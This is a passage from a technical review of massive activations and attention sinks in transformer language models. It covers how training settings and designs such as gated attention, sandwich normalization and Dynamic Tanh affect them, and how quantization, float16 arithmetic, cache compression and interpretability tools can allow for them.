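The balance describes the rise and the peak but not the decline. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the norm of the writing weights kept rising, from 10.8 to 11.5, while the massive activation shrank. The activation per unit of weight fell from 4.2 to 3.2, and McClendon and colleagues did not establish why.

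Shangwen Sun et al. varied the training settings of their 7-billion-parameter baseline, which has a learning rate of 0.0003, weight decay of 0.1, an AdamW $\beta_2$ of 0.95 and 100 billion training tokens. The setting $\beta_2$ controls how long AdamW remembers past gradient sizes. Each row below changes one thing:

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
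| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Learning rate 0.000075 | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| Learning rate 0.0006 | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
| Learning rate 0.0012 | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |
| Learning rate never lowered | 10.7 | 56.8% | 2,870 |
| $\beta_2$ of 0.9 | 10.1 | 49.0% | 2,832 |
| $\beta_2$ of 0.999 | 10.7 | 20.9% | 1,855 |
| 200 billion tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

Removing weight decay more than tripled the largest activation, as the balance account predicts, but two values of $\lambda$, one of them zero, are too few to test the square-root law at this scale. Sinks, however, became rarer without decay. Gu and colleagues likewise found that more weight decay tends to produce more sink heads in small models, so stronger decay is a way to shrink spikes but not to reduce sinks.

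Doubling the training data halved the largest activation, even though the model improved and more of its heads had attention sinks. This resembles the late decline in the 51-million-parameter model, but the longer run also had a different learning-rate schedule. The table has only one run per setting, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### Why some dimensions survive

In Pythia-410M, the spike token's activation vector starts with many large dimensions, but by the end of training three of them make up almost its entire length. The others shrink at different times between step 16,000 and the end. The three gain about 2.9 times as much in total as the others lose, so their growth isn't simply a transfer from the others.

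McClendon and colleagues could not find what separates the survivors from the others. They compared $\tilde G$ for the ten dimensions that were largest at the end of training with $\tilde G$ for those that had been among the top 40 at step 16,000 but later lost more than 80% of their size. The two groups' values overlapped, and one survivor had a negative value. Across seeds of smaller Pythia models, the number of survivors was also unrelated to how much attention the sink received.

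These measurements could have missed a real difference. McClendon and colleagues computed the Pythia gradients by running WikiText passages through released checkpoints, then approximated AdamW's division afterward. They did save the optimizer's own records for the 51-million-parameter model, but no small group of dimensions ever separated from the rest in that model.

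## How to train a model without them

V-scale and stronger weight decay shrink massive activations by acting on gradients and weights. Other designs start from a hypothesis about what these activations do for attention and give the model another way to do it.

Shangwen Sun et al. made the widest comparison in *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks* (ICML). Their unmodified 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion tokens, has a perplexity of 10.1, a sink ratio of 46.0% and a largest activation of 3,818. They then changed one part of the design at a time and trained each design once. A largest activation below 100 rules out massive activations by definition. The study does not give medians, so a largest activation of 200 or 500 only makes them unlikely.

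### Explicit attention biases

A spike token offers every head a nearly constant key and value. Mingjie Sun et al. tried making both of them parameters. They gave each head a learned key $k'$ and a learned value $v'$, which join the keys and values of the text:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V;k',v') = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[\,K^{\top}\;\;k'\,]}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)\begin{bmatrix} V \\ v'^{\top} \end{bmatrix}$$

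Every token can attend to this key-value pair as if it belonged to an extra token in the text. The pair exists only inside the attention step, so the model does not have to overwrite a real token's hidden state to store a constant.

"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" compares three small GPT-2 models, each trained on about 2 billion tokens: a standard one, one with a learned sink token at the start of every text, and one with a learned key-value pair added to each attention head. All three reached the same validation score, 3.04. The paper labels this perplexity, but it is almost certainly the loss, which would make the perplexity about 21. Only the model with the learned pairs had no massive activations. Its largest activations grew gradually with depth instead. Its attention was as concentrated as the standard model's, but most of it went to the learned pair, even in the first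 layer.

Three other versions failed to prevent massive activations in GPT-2. The first set both $k'$ and $v'$ to zero, which is equivalent to adding 1 to the denominator of softmax. This let a head discard attention but did not supply a constant. The second added a learned $v'$ directly to the attention output, which supplied a constant but gave heads no way to discard surplus attention. Neither a constant nor a way to discard attention was therefore enough by itself. The third extended the queries and keys by one learned feature.

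*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul and colleagues, 2024) also tested the version of softmax with the larger denominator. According to *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026), this change removed the sink but left the massive activations in place. GPT-OSS, whose softmax has a similar extra term, also has massive activations.

The success with GPT-2 has not carried over well. Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 billion tokens. The learned pairs again shrank the spikes, but throughout training the model scored lower than the standard one on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a short passage. Mingjie Sun et al. had compared only the validation score, which might not reveal this gap.

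In the one-billion-parameter LLaMA-style model, the learned pairs did not reduce the spikes at all, and mean accuracy on downstream tasks fell from 50.3% to 49.6%. Attention went mainly to the learned pair from layer 3 to layer 6 and then returned to the BOS token. Having a BOS token in every training text does not by itself make the pair redundant, because the GPT-2 models in the same study also had one and the pair kept its attention. The two architectures differ in size, normalization, position encoding and feed-forward blocks, and the experiment does not show which difference matters.

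### Changing the normalization

The reference model normalizes what a block reads but not what it writes. A step-up block can therefore add thousands to a feature dimension in one step. Sandwich normalization puts a second RMSNorm on the block's output:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{RMSNorm}_{\text{out}}\big(F_\ell(\mathrm{RMSNorm}_{\text{in}}(h_{\ell-1}))\big)$$

Here $F_\ell$ is a single block. With gains of 1, the squares of the output's entries add up to $d$, so no entry can exceed $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 in a model with 4,096 dimensions. A single block would need a gain of about 40 to output an entry of 2,600.

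Shangwen Sun et al. trained this design and two others:

| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input only (reference) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, query-key variant | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

All three reduced the largest activation at no cost in perplexity, and the sinks survived.

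Sandwich normalization limits a spike only as long as the learned gains stay small. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalize both the inputs and outputs of their blocks, yet Gemma-3-27B has the largest activation in the survey by Chen and colleagues, at 696,320. Owen and colleagues describe an investigation that traced float16 failures in Gemma 3 to excessively large values from the output normalization layers. Capping the output gains during training would be an obvious next experiment.

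The query-key variant drops the normalization at the block's input and normalizes only the queries and keys. Spikes nearly disappear, and Shangwen Sun et al. conclude that models produce them mainly to influence queries and keys. Another explanation is that spikes become too disruptive in this design, because the value projection now reads the hidden state at its full size, and a spike of 3,000 would produce a value vector that overwhelms all the others. Sun et al. took the query-key normalization from Olmo 3. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3.

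Dynamic Tanh replaces normalization with a function that treats each entry separately:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x_i) = g_i \tanh(\alpha x_i) + b_i$$

The scale $\alpha$, the gains $g_i$ and the constants $b_i$ are learned. With $\alpha = 1$, the tanh turns entries of 3 and 3,000 into almost the same number, about 1, and an entry of 0.2 becomes 0.197 whether or not the same token has a spike. Under RMSNorm, a spike shrinks the rest of the vector toward zero, which makes the token look the same in every text. Dynamic Tanh removes this effect because it transforms each entry separately, and increasing an entry beyond a few units has almost no effect on the output. The first token is still the sink, with a higher sink ratio than in the reference model, so a model can evidently make a token attract attention without making its hidden state large.

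Owen and colleagues tried Dynamic Tanh in their one-billion-parameter model, along with Target Variance Rescaling, which rescales weight matrices during training to stabilize their variance. The ratios below come from dividing the published, rounded values.

| Change | Largest activation | Median | Ratio | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,416 | 0.8 | 1,770 | 50.3% |
| Attention biases | 1,512 | 3.1 | 488 | 49.6% |
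| Dynamic Tanh | 47 | 1.8 | 26 | 49.9% |
| Weight rescaling | 235 | 0.2 | 1,175 | 52.5% |
| Attention biases and weight rescaling | 158 | 0.7 | 226 | 52.0% |
| Dynamic Tanh and weight rescaling | 45 | 1.3 | 35 | 50.3% |

Weight rescaling alone made the largest activation six times smaller, but it also made the median four times smaller. Most of the reduction therefore came from the whole hidden state shrinking, which RMSNorm cancels. Adding attention biases brought the ratio of the largest activation to the median well below 1,000, mostly because the median rose again.

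The most accurate model in the table still had massive activations, though barely. Combining Dynamic Tanh with weight rescaling removed them but only matched the baseline's accuracy. The gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from rescaling the weights, not from removing the massive activations. Attention stayed concentrated on a few tokens in every version.

Dynamic Tanh also needed more care in training. Owen and colleagues had to scale up the token embeddings to make the model converge, and downstream scores were drastically worse when they initialized the weights with any spread other than the one they chose.

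### Gated attention

A head that has nothing to contribute to a token can send its attention to a first token with a short value vector. Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave heads a more direct way to output nothing. They multiplied the attention output $o_t$ by a gate:

$$\tilde{o}_t = \sigma(W_g x_t) \odot o_t$$

The function $\sigma$ maps every number to a value between 0 and 1, $W_g$ is a learned matrix, and $x_t$ is the hidden state of the attending token. When the gate is near zero, the head adds almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to.

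In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate reduced attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to 94, according to Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*

Shangwen Sun et al. varied what the gate depends on and how many separate gates a layer has:

| Gate depends on | Separate gate for each | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
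|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current hidden state | channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Current hidden state | head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Current hidden state | token, shared by all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Nothing (learned constant) | channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Nothing (learned constant) | head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Nothing (learned constant) | layer | 10.2 | 44.3% | 1,797 |
| Position | – | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
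| Token embedding | – | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Only gates that read the current hidden state come close to eliminating the spikes. Simple algebra explains why a constant gate cannot replace a sink. If $c$ is the gate and $W_O$ the matrix that carries the head's output back to the residual stream, then

$$W_O\,(c \odot o_t) = \big(W_O\,\mathrm{diag}(c)\big)\,o_t .$$

The gate only rescales the columns of $W_O$, which the model could have learned to do without the gate. It cannot turn a head on for one token and off for the next.

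A constant gate still halved the largest activation, from 3,818 to about 1,900. The gate adds nothing to what the model can compute, so the reduction must come from a change in how training proceeds or from chance. A twofold drop in these single runs is therefore weak evidence that a design suppresses spikes, though the drop to around 200 is stronger evidence.

A gate computed from the token embedding can vary between tokens, but it has the same value for a given token in every context. This is too limited for a head like the one in Gemma-7B that acts when the previous token is an apostrophe, because the current token's embedding contains no information about the previous token.

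With the gate shared by all heads, the largest activation fell twelvefold, but the sink ratio fell by only about a third. Rizwan and colleagues report that Qiu and colleagues found something similar with a shared gate score: activations shrank, but 30.1% of attention still went to the first token. A shared gate can only turn off all the heads at once, so a single head that should contribute nothing would still need a sink.

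In November 2026, Kim and colleagues compared models with and without a gate. The largest activation in a one-billion-parameter Qwen model without the gate was 17,536, on the first token in layer 8, while no activation in the gated version exceeded 378. In the gated Pythia-410M model, the average per-layer maximum stayed below 70 at all 56 measured checkpoints, so the spikes did not form during training and later fade.

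The gated Pythia model predicted text slightly better, with a WikiText perplexity of 27.99, compared with 29.53. Its mean score on eight tasks was 46.06, up from 44.96. Kim and colleagues adjusted the size of the feed-forward blocks to offset the gate's extra parameters, so the gain is not simply due to a bigger model.

Kim and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to predict the next token from the hidden states of the Qwen models. In layers 8 to 28 of the ungated model, these classifiers did worse than giving every token equal probability. After they standardized the feature dimensions and trained the classifiers for longer, the gated and ungated models gave similar results. The hidden states with spikes contained the same information, but the spikes made it hard to extract. Anyone who fits classifiers to an ungated model should standardize the dimensions first.

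A model takes time to learn to use its gates. Rizwan and colleagues trained models of about one million parameters in September 2026 and found that the gate cut the largest activation from 74.9 to 36.2. Average attention to the first token fell from 31.6% to 26.1%, but this drop is small compared with the spread among the three ungated runs, which ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%. After 1,500 training steps, the gates were still mostly open, with an average value of 0.686, compared with 0.116 for Qiu and colleagues' trained gates. Logging the average gate value takes little compute and would show early on whether a new model has started to use its gates.

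### Replacing the optimizer

Kaul and colleagues looked for the cause in the optimizer rather than the architecture. AdamW scales each coordinate of the update separately, which gives individual feature dimensions a special status they would not have if the optimizer did not depend on the choice of coordinates. They proposed OrthoAdam, which first transforms the gradients with orthogonal matrices so that the scaling no longer lines up with single dimensions.

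The idea fits what McClendon and colleagues measured in Pythia-410M, where, without AdamW's division, the push on the large dimensions was too weak to overcome weight decay. Adjusting AdamW's settings is a poor substitute for replacing it. None of the settings Shangwen Sun et al. tried brought the largest activation below 1,400.

### Spikes without sinks

The normalization runs show that strong sinks can exist without large spikes. Evidence for the reverse comes from runs in which Shangwen Sun et al. changed which positions counted toward the training loss. The model still read the text from the beginning, but the loss included only its predictions within a given range.

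| Scored positions | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 (reference) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

Shortening the range of scored positions hardly affected the sinks as long as the range included the start of the text. Leaving out the start nearly eliminated the sinks, while the spikes became up to eleven times larger. The runs that scored positions 1,024 to 5,120 and 2,048 to 6,144 are the fairest comparisons, because they scored about as many positions as the reference run and reached about the same perplexity.

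Shangwen Sun et al. infer that sinks help with short-range prediction. Heads with a sink attend mostly to nearby tokens, and sending the surplus attention to the first token keeps distant context from interfering. A model that never has to predict from a short context needs sinks less.

The runs show that huge spikes can coexist with weak sinks at the start of a text. They don't show that the model has no sinks, because the sink ratio covers only the first 64 positions. A lower sink ratio also doesn't always come with larger spikes, since the run with the lowest ratio had a fairly modest largest activation of 7,193.

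Rizwan and colleagues ran a more extreme version on their small ungated model, computing the loss only on the final answer to a retrieval question. Attention to the first token fell from 31.6% to 4.9%, and accuracy on the question did not drop. This supports the idea that sinks depend on which predictions count toward the loss. But the largest activation also fell, from 74.9 to 26.2, whereas it rose in the 7-billion-parameter runs.

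Making attention heads smaller weakens both attention sinks and massive activations but raises perplexity. When Shangwen Sun et al. reduced the dimension of each head from 128 to 8, the sink ratio fell to 4.1% and the largest activation to 291, but perplexity rose to 11.3. Part of that rise came from the loss of total attention width. With 512 such heads, which restores the original width, perplexity was 10.7 and the sink ratio 11.0%. They attribute the weaker sinks to small heads having too few dimensions to keep the sink's key separate from the keys of other tokens.

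### A contrary result

Vemula argues that massive activations serve a function because they came back in a new architecture that should have made them unnecessary. The experiment tested the hypothesis that massive activations arise from a conflict between two uses of the residual stream, as a scratchpad that layers overwrite and as the place that holds the answer for the final projection to read.

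Vemula's architecture separates these uses. Blocks write to and erase from a scratch stream $D$. A second stream $C$ starts at zero, and blocks can only add to it:

$$C_\ell = C_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\,P(D_\ell)$$

The gate $c_\ell$ lies between 0 and 1, and $P$ is a learned map. By the end of training, the final projection takes only $C$ as input. If the hypothesis were right, $C$ should have no outliers.

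The table shows the results for models with 290 million parameters. Each feature dimension has an average magnitude over all tokens, and the dimension ratio is the largest of these averages divided by the median. The start-token ratio is the magnitude of the leading dimension on the first token divided by its average over all tokens.

| What the final projection reads | Dimension ratio | Start-token ratio |
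|---|---|---|
| Standard residual stream | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Residual stream with normalized queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Stream $C$ | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Stream $C$ with a penalty on additions | 6.3 | 4.69 |

An outlier did appear in $C$, smaller than in the standard model but more concentrated on the first token. A stronger penalty on adding to $C$ made the outlier even more concentrated there. Perplexity was similar in all four models, between 55.4 and 57.7.

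These outliers are probably not massive activations. In a text of 1,000 tokens with an entry of 2,600 on the first token and 0.2 elsewhere, the start-token ratio would be about 930. The standard model's ratio is 1.01, so its leading dimension is about as large on the first token as on the others, which is the pattern of an outlier feature.

The design also doesn't prevent outliers in $C$. The map $P$ starts as the identity, so $C$ begins training as a weighted sum of copies of $D$, and the outlier in $C$ is in the same dimension as the one in $D$. It may have been copied from $D$ and never removed, which would be weaker evidence that the model needs it than if the model had rebuilt it. The blocks also still use softmax attention and normalize only their inputs, the two features identified as causes in most other explanations.

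Vemula acknowledges the small scale and the single seed. The result counts against one explanation of massive activations, that they come from a conflict between scratchpad and answer, but it does not contradict the experiments with gates or normalization. In Vemula's own comparison, normalizing the queries and keys cut the dimension ratio from 28.3 to 6.8 at a similar perplexity.

### What recent open-weight models use

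Some large released models now use the attention gate, including Qwen3-Next, according to Kim and colleagues. Rizwan and colleagues report that Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses gated full attention in 24 of its 93 layers and linear attention in the other 69. The model also replaces the residual stream's running sum with a learned weighting of earlier outputs, so a spike from an early layer would no longer reach every later layer automatically. Its technical report gives benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks or activations.

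Results from hybrid models suggest looking for spikes and sinks separately in Kimi K3, because ranking tokens by activation size could miss the sink. In the hybrids that Su and colleagues studied, sink tokens ranked lower and less consistently by activation size than in models with full attention throughout. The token with the largest activation also changed more often from layer to layer.

Chen and colleagues measured several other recent model families. Peak activations in the Qwen family rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and then dropped sharply in Qwen3.5. The peak is 35,328 in Qwen3-32B but only about 1,850 in Qwen3.5-27B, and three of the four Qwen3.5 models don't meet the definition of having massive activations. Gating would be a natural explanation if Qwen3.5 kept the design of Qwen3-Next, but Chen and colleagues make no claim about what caused the drop.

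In both Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, the largest activation in the mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion parameters is at most one-fourteenth of that in the ordinary model of similar size. These are only two pairs, however, and Mixtral, also a mixture-of-experts model, reaches 7,100.

The effect of longer training is also unknown. Most of the designs in this comparison have been tested on 100 billion tokens or fewer, while released models train on trillions. Chen and colleagues measured four published checkpoints of the open model Ling-mini and found that the peak activation rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion. In the 7-billion-parameter runs, by contrast, going from 100 to 200 billion tokens halved the largest activation. A designer who wants to keep a model free of spikes therefore has reason to keep measuring activations until training ends.

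## How to allow for them in a finished model

Few people who use a language model can retrain it, so if the model has massive activations, they have to keep those values from distorting everything around them. They can't simply delete the values, because many models collapse without them.

### Low-precision arithmetic

Quantization stores each number as a whole number of steps. In a symmetric 8-bit format the count runs from −127 to 127, so the largest entry sets the step size. For the text in which LLaMA-2-7B reaches 2,622, the step is

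$$s=\frac{2622}{127}\approx 20.6 .$$

Any entry with a magnitude below about 10.3 rounds to zero. The median magnitude is 0.2, so almost all entries in the hidden states become zero. Fitting the range to the data, from −1,547 to 2,622, only reduces the step to 16.3. A step of 0.2 would take 15 bits.

Most systems quantize the inputs to matrix multiplications rather than the hidden state. The input to attention has already passed through RMSNorm, which reduces the largest spike to about 55. If all tokens share one scale, the quantization step is then 0.43. An ordinary token's entries have a root mean square of 1, so most of them round to within two steps of zero. The input to $W_{\text{down}}$ is not normalized first, and Chen, Liu and colleagues measured values above 1,500 there in layer 2 of LLaMA-2-7B (*PrefixQuant*, 2024).

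The simplest remedy is to compute a separate scale for each token as it arrives. 4-bit systems quantize activations this way, according to *PLoQ* (2026). A spike then reduces precision only for its own token, which does little harm at 8 bits. The two spikes at the input to attention, 55.1 and −32.5, become 127 and −75 steps, which preserves their ratio almost exactly. The token's other entries round to zero, but RMSNorm had already made them negligible.

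Separate scales make the model somewhat slower. In *Prefixing Attention Sinks can Mitigate Activation Outliers for Large Language Model Quantization*, Son, Park and colleagues (2024) timed LLaMA-3-8B at 51.8 milliseconds per generated token with separate scales and 48.7 with a single fixed scale. The gap can widen when several processors share a model, because they have to exchange the scales.

### Moving the spikes into a prefix

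A prefix makes a single scale workable. The developer puts a few tokens where spikes occur in front of every text, runs them once through the unquantized model, and saves their keys and values at full precision. Later tokens attend to the prefix only through those keys and values, so the quantized model never has to compute a hidden state with a spike. In LLaMA-2-7B, this also prevents the spike on the first period of the text, because the prefix already contains a period.

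To choose the prefix, Son and colleagues tried every token in the vocabulary, kept the one that most reduced the quantization error on a sample text, and repeated this until adding another token no longer halved the error. They then trained the saved keys and values directly, to lower both the quantization error and the prediction loss. The table shows perplexity on WikiText-2 with 8-bit weights and activations.

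| Activation scale | LLaMA-2-7B | With prefix | LLaMA-3-8B | With prefix | Mistral-7B | With prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quantization | 5.47 | – | 6.13 | – | 5.25 | – |
| One, fixed in advance | 9,250 | 5.98 | 9,759 | 7.41 | 85.51 | 5.84 |
| One, recomputed for each input | 8.01 | 5.69 | 23.86 | 7.30 | 67.86 | 5.59 |
| One per token | 5.47 | 5.37 | 6.22 | 6.15 | 5.30 | 5.21 |

The prefix cut the largest entry at the input to LLaMA-2-7B's last layer from 2,461 to 26 and left the median almost unchanged. A fixed scale raised OPT-6.7B's perplexity only from 10.86 to 11.45, so there was little room for improvement in that model.

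With one scale per token and a prefix, quantized LLaMA-2-7B beats its unquantized version. Removing quantization error can't explain that, so training the prefix must also have improved prediction. But most of the benefit comes from the searched prefix, before any training. In LLaMA-3-8B with a recomputed scale, that prefix alone raised mean accuracy from 58.9% to 67.8%, and training added less than a point.

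The remaining loss in accuracy is also larger than perplexity indicates. On GSM8K math problems, LLaMA-3-8B scored 48.8% unquantized and 42.6% with only its cache compressed to 2 bits. Adding a fixed activation scale and a prefix lowered the score to 38.3%.

The search takes about 12 hours for LLaMA-3-8B on four graphics cards. Chen, Liu and colleagues replaced it with a count. They flag a token if its largest entry is more than 64 times the typical token's largest entry, find how many such tokens a text usually has, and use the most frequent ones as the prefix, with the BOS token at the end. For LLaMA-2-7B, this takes 12 seconds and gives a period, a line break and BOS. For LLaMA-3-8B, the prefix is BOS alone.

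They also show why 4-bit models need the prefix more than 8-bit ones. Even with a separate quantization scale for each token, two tokens out of 2,048 caused 94.7% of the error in the output of LLaMA-2-7B's second layer. Rotation, a common alternative, multiplies the activations by an orthogonal matrix to spread each large entry over all dimensions. It lowered the error from 54.63 to 7.88, but some error remained because the spike token's vector was still far longer than the others. Adding the prefix lowered the error to 0.04. In LLaMA-3-8B with 4-bit weights, activations and cache, the prefix reduced perplexity from 11.70 to 7.53. That comparison excludes the fine-tuning that contributes to the method's headline results.

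### Overflow in float16

The largest number float16 can hold is 65,504. *Fine-tune & Run Gemma 3* (2025), a post by the fine-tuning software company Unsloth, reports that every Gemma 3 model from 1 to 27 billion parameters produces values above this limit, so activations and gradients become infinite. The problem affects older graphics cards such as the T4, the V100 and the RTX 20 series, whose fast matrix units support float16 but not bfloat16.

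A single infinite activation can make the model's output unusable for a whole text. RMSNorm divides infinity by infinity, which gives "not a number" (NaN), and attention then spreads the NaN from the first token to every later one. This failure is at least easy to notice.

Spikes far below the float16 limit can still cause a failure, because RMSNorm squares its inputs and the square of 256 already exceeds that limit. If a program computes the squares in float16, a spike of 2,600 gives an infinite root mean square, and dividing by it turns every finite entry of the token into zero. The program reports no error, but the token's key and value become zero, much as they would if the whole hidden state had been zeroed.

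Unsloth's remedy for Gemma 3 is to keep the activations between operations in bfloat16, convert them to float16 only for matrix multiplications, and run the remaining operations, including normalization, in float32. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* used float32 throughout in its Gemma 3 experiments, which is simpler but can make matrix multiplication 4 to 10 times slower.

Bfloat16 avoids the overflow but rounds coarsely. Near 696,320, the peak in Gemma-3-27B, neighboring bfloat16 values are 4,096 apart, so an update of less than about 2,000 to that entry has no effect. Float32 is better for measuring small changes in a spike.

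### Stored keys and values

A model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This cache grows with the text. Dropping the oldest tokens limits its size, but the model's output breaks down once the text outgrows the cache and the first token is dropped.

The formula for a head's output shows why. With share $P_t$ of the attention on the spike tokens,

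$$o_t\approx P_t\,v_s+(1-P_t)\,\bar v_t \quad\text{becomes}\quad o_t\approx\bar v_t$$

when they leave the cache, because softmax divides their share among the tokens that remain. If $P_t$ was 0.95, the ordinary tokens now contribute 20 times as much. A head that was adding almost nothing suddenly adds a full-sized update, and the same thing happens in most heads at once.

Keeping a few initial tokens fixes this. Xiao and colleagues ran LLaMA-2-7B over 400,000 tokens of books with a cache of 4,096 tokens. Perplexity was 3,360 with only recent tokens, 11.88 with the first token added, 9.59 with the first four and 9.54 with the first eight. Falcon-7B needed only one. The program has to number tokens by their place in the cache rather than in the original text, so it stores keys before rotating them and applies the rotation at each step.

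Caching only the first and most recent tokens keeps a model fluent, but the information in the dropped tokens is lost. In *ValueDiff*, Park, Choi and Lee (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on tasks that require finding and combining information in 8,000 tokens, with room in the cache for about 2,000. The model retained 40% of its normal score with this method, and 90% when tokens were chosen by how distinctive their keys were.

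Compressing the cache is less disruptive than dropping tokens, but spike tokens again need care. Their keys and values are unusually small, which causes problems when they share a scale with other tokens. Suppose one entry of the key lies between 8 and 10 on ordinary tokens and near 0 on the spike token. A 2-bit code has three steps, so including the spike token widens each step from 0.67 to 3.3. In *KVSink*, Su and Yuan (2025) measured such effects in LLaMA-2-7B and found that excluding the spike tokens reduced the error by up to 81% when the ranges for each token's keys were fixed in advance.

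Most systems protect the first few tokens and nothing else, which misses spikes on later delimiters. Su and Yuan instead look for the spikes:

1. Before deployment, find the step-up layer and one spike dimension.
2. While the model reads a prompt, inspect that dimension after that layer.
3. Take the tokens with the largest values there, usually five.
4. Keep their keys and values at 16 bits and compress the rest.

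The search for spiking tokens runs once per prompt and doesn't need attention weights, which fast attention programs don't expose. It misses spikes that first appear in text the model generates. With a 4-bit cache in LLaMA-2-70B, where many delimiters spike, protecting five detected tokens brought perplexity to within 2.5 of the uncompressed model, while protecting the first five tokens left perplexity at 59.5.

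They also added the method to KVQuant, a 2-bit scheme that protects only the first token. Perplexity on WikiText-2 fell in all four models:

| Model | 16-bit cache | 2-bit, first token protected | 2-bit, five detected tokens protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.12 | 7.46 | 6.52 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 4.57 | 16.26 | 5.10 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 5.75 | 7.31 | 6.77 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.75 | 9.75 | 8.83 |

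The largest gain is puzzling, because LLaMA-2-13B has massive activations only on its first token. Other tokens may have weaker outliers that don't meet the definition of massive activations. The prefix that Chen, Liu and colleagues found for this model supports this explanation, because it contains "the" and a period as well as BOS. But the table compares five protected tokens with one, so some of the benefit may come from the number protected. Protecting the first five tokens in KVQuant would show whether it does.

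*BellowsKV* (2026) notes that nearly every method for dropping tokens still exempts fixed positions, namely an initial region and a recent window. Shao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FlagRot*, compress keys and values to 2.5 bits each but keep the first 4 and the latest 128 tokens in bfloat16. This protection is probably adequate for models such as LLaMA-3-8B, whose outlier tokens are all at the start, but compression still lowers scores. On tasks with 128,000 tokens of text, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 73.7 uncompressed, 62.3 with an existing 2-bit method and 65.2 with FlagRot, and both compressed versions had this protection.

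In some newer models the first token matters less. Park and colleagues measured a sink ratio of 86–90% in Llama 3 but near zero in Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS has a sink on its first token, but the learned number in its softmax could keep that sink below the threshold of 0.3. Their method, which ranks tokens by how far their value vectors lie from the average, preserved 91–98% of the normal score in these models with a quarter of the cache. However, every method they tested kept the first token regardless of its rank, so the results don't show that it's safe to drop.

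### Similarity, sparse autoencoders and probes

Spikes can dominate any measurement that adds up squares or products over the hidden state. In the LLaMA-2-7B example with spikes of 2,557 and −1,507, the two spikes have a combined length of 2,968, while all the other entries together have a length of 19. Two tokens with these spikes have a cosine similarity of 0.99996 even if their other entries are unrelated.

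Averaging over a text dilutes the spike but doesn't remove it. In the mean of 100 tokens, one spike token still contributes a vector of length 30, while the ordinary tokens together contribute at most 19. Two texts whose ordinary parts are perpendicular would still have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, so a search engine that compares such averages would rate all texts as similar.

Leaving out the spike tokens solves this. Timkey and van Schijndel recommended another remedy, standardization, which subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If one token in 1,000 has an entry of 2,557 in some dimension, that dimension's standard deviation is about 81, and an ordinary variation of 0.3 shrinks to 0.004. The dimension then carries almost no information about ordinary tokens. Computing the mean and standard deviation without the spike tokens avoids this.

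Interpretability researchers train sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild each hidden state from a few directions out of a large learned set. Training minimizes squared error, so spikes distort it badly. In a text of 1,000 tokens with one spike token, an autoencoder could account for 96% of the hidden states' total squared length by learning a single direction, even if it reconstructed nothing of the other 999 tokens.

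Rescaling the data by one constant makes the problem worse. If a researcher chooses the constant so that the average squared length equals a standard value, including the spike token makes every ordinary hidden state a fifth as long as it would otherwise be. The squared error on those tokens falls 25-fold, but a penalty proportional to the size of the coefficients falls only fivefold, so the autoencoder uses fewer directions than the researcher intended.

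It's better to exclude spike tokens from the autoencoder's training, or to scale every token's activation vector to the same length. Excluding the first token loses little information, because its small entries mostly identify a single word, but excluding delimiters could remove real context. If tokens are excluded, anyone who later uses the autoencoder must skip them too, because its output on them is meaningless.

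Massive activations also cause problems for probes, which are simple classifiers trained on hidden states. A weight of 0.001 on a spike dimension adds 2.6 to a spike token's score, enough to outweigh the other dimensions. Kim and colleagues found that the hidden states may still contain information that a probe misses, so a probe's failure on raw activations is poor evidence that the layer lacks it.

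### Reading attention maps

Heavy attention to a spike token has little to do with the token's meaning. Xiao and colleagues replaced the first tokens with line breaks, and the model still attended to them heavily. The attention weight also overstates the token's effect, since its value vector is often short. Plotting the weight times the length of the value vector shows the effect more accurately.

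High attention alone doesn't prove that a token is a sink. Su, Zhang and colleagues define a sink as a token that receives much attention but contributes little to the task. The first word of a prompt may receive high attention because it names the person the question is about. Replacing that word with another is a simple test. If the attention stays the same, it depends on the position or the spike rather than the word.

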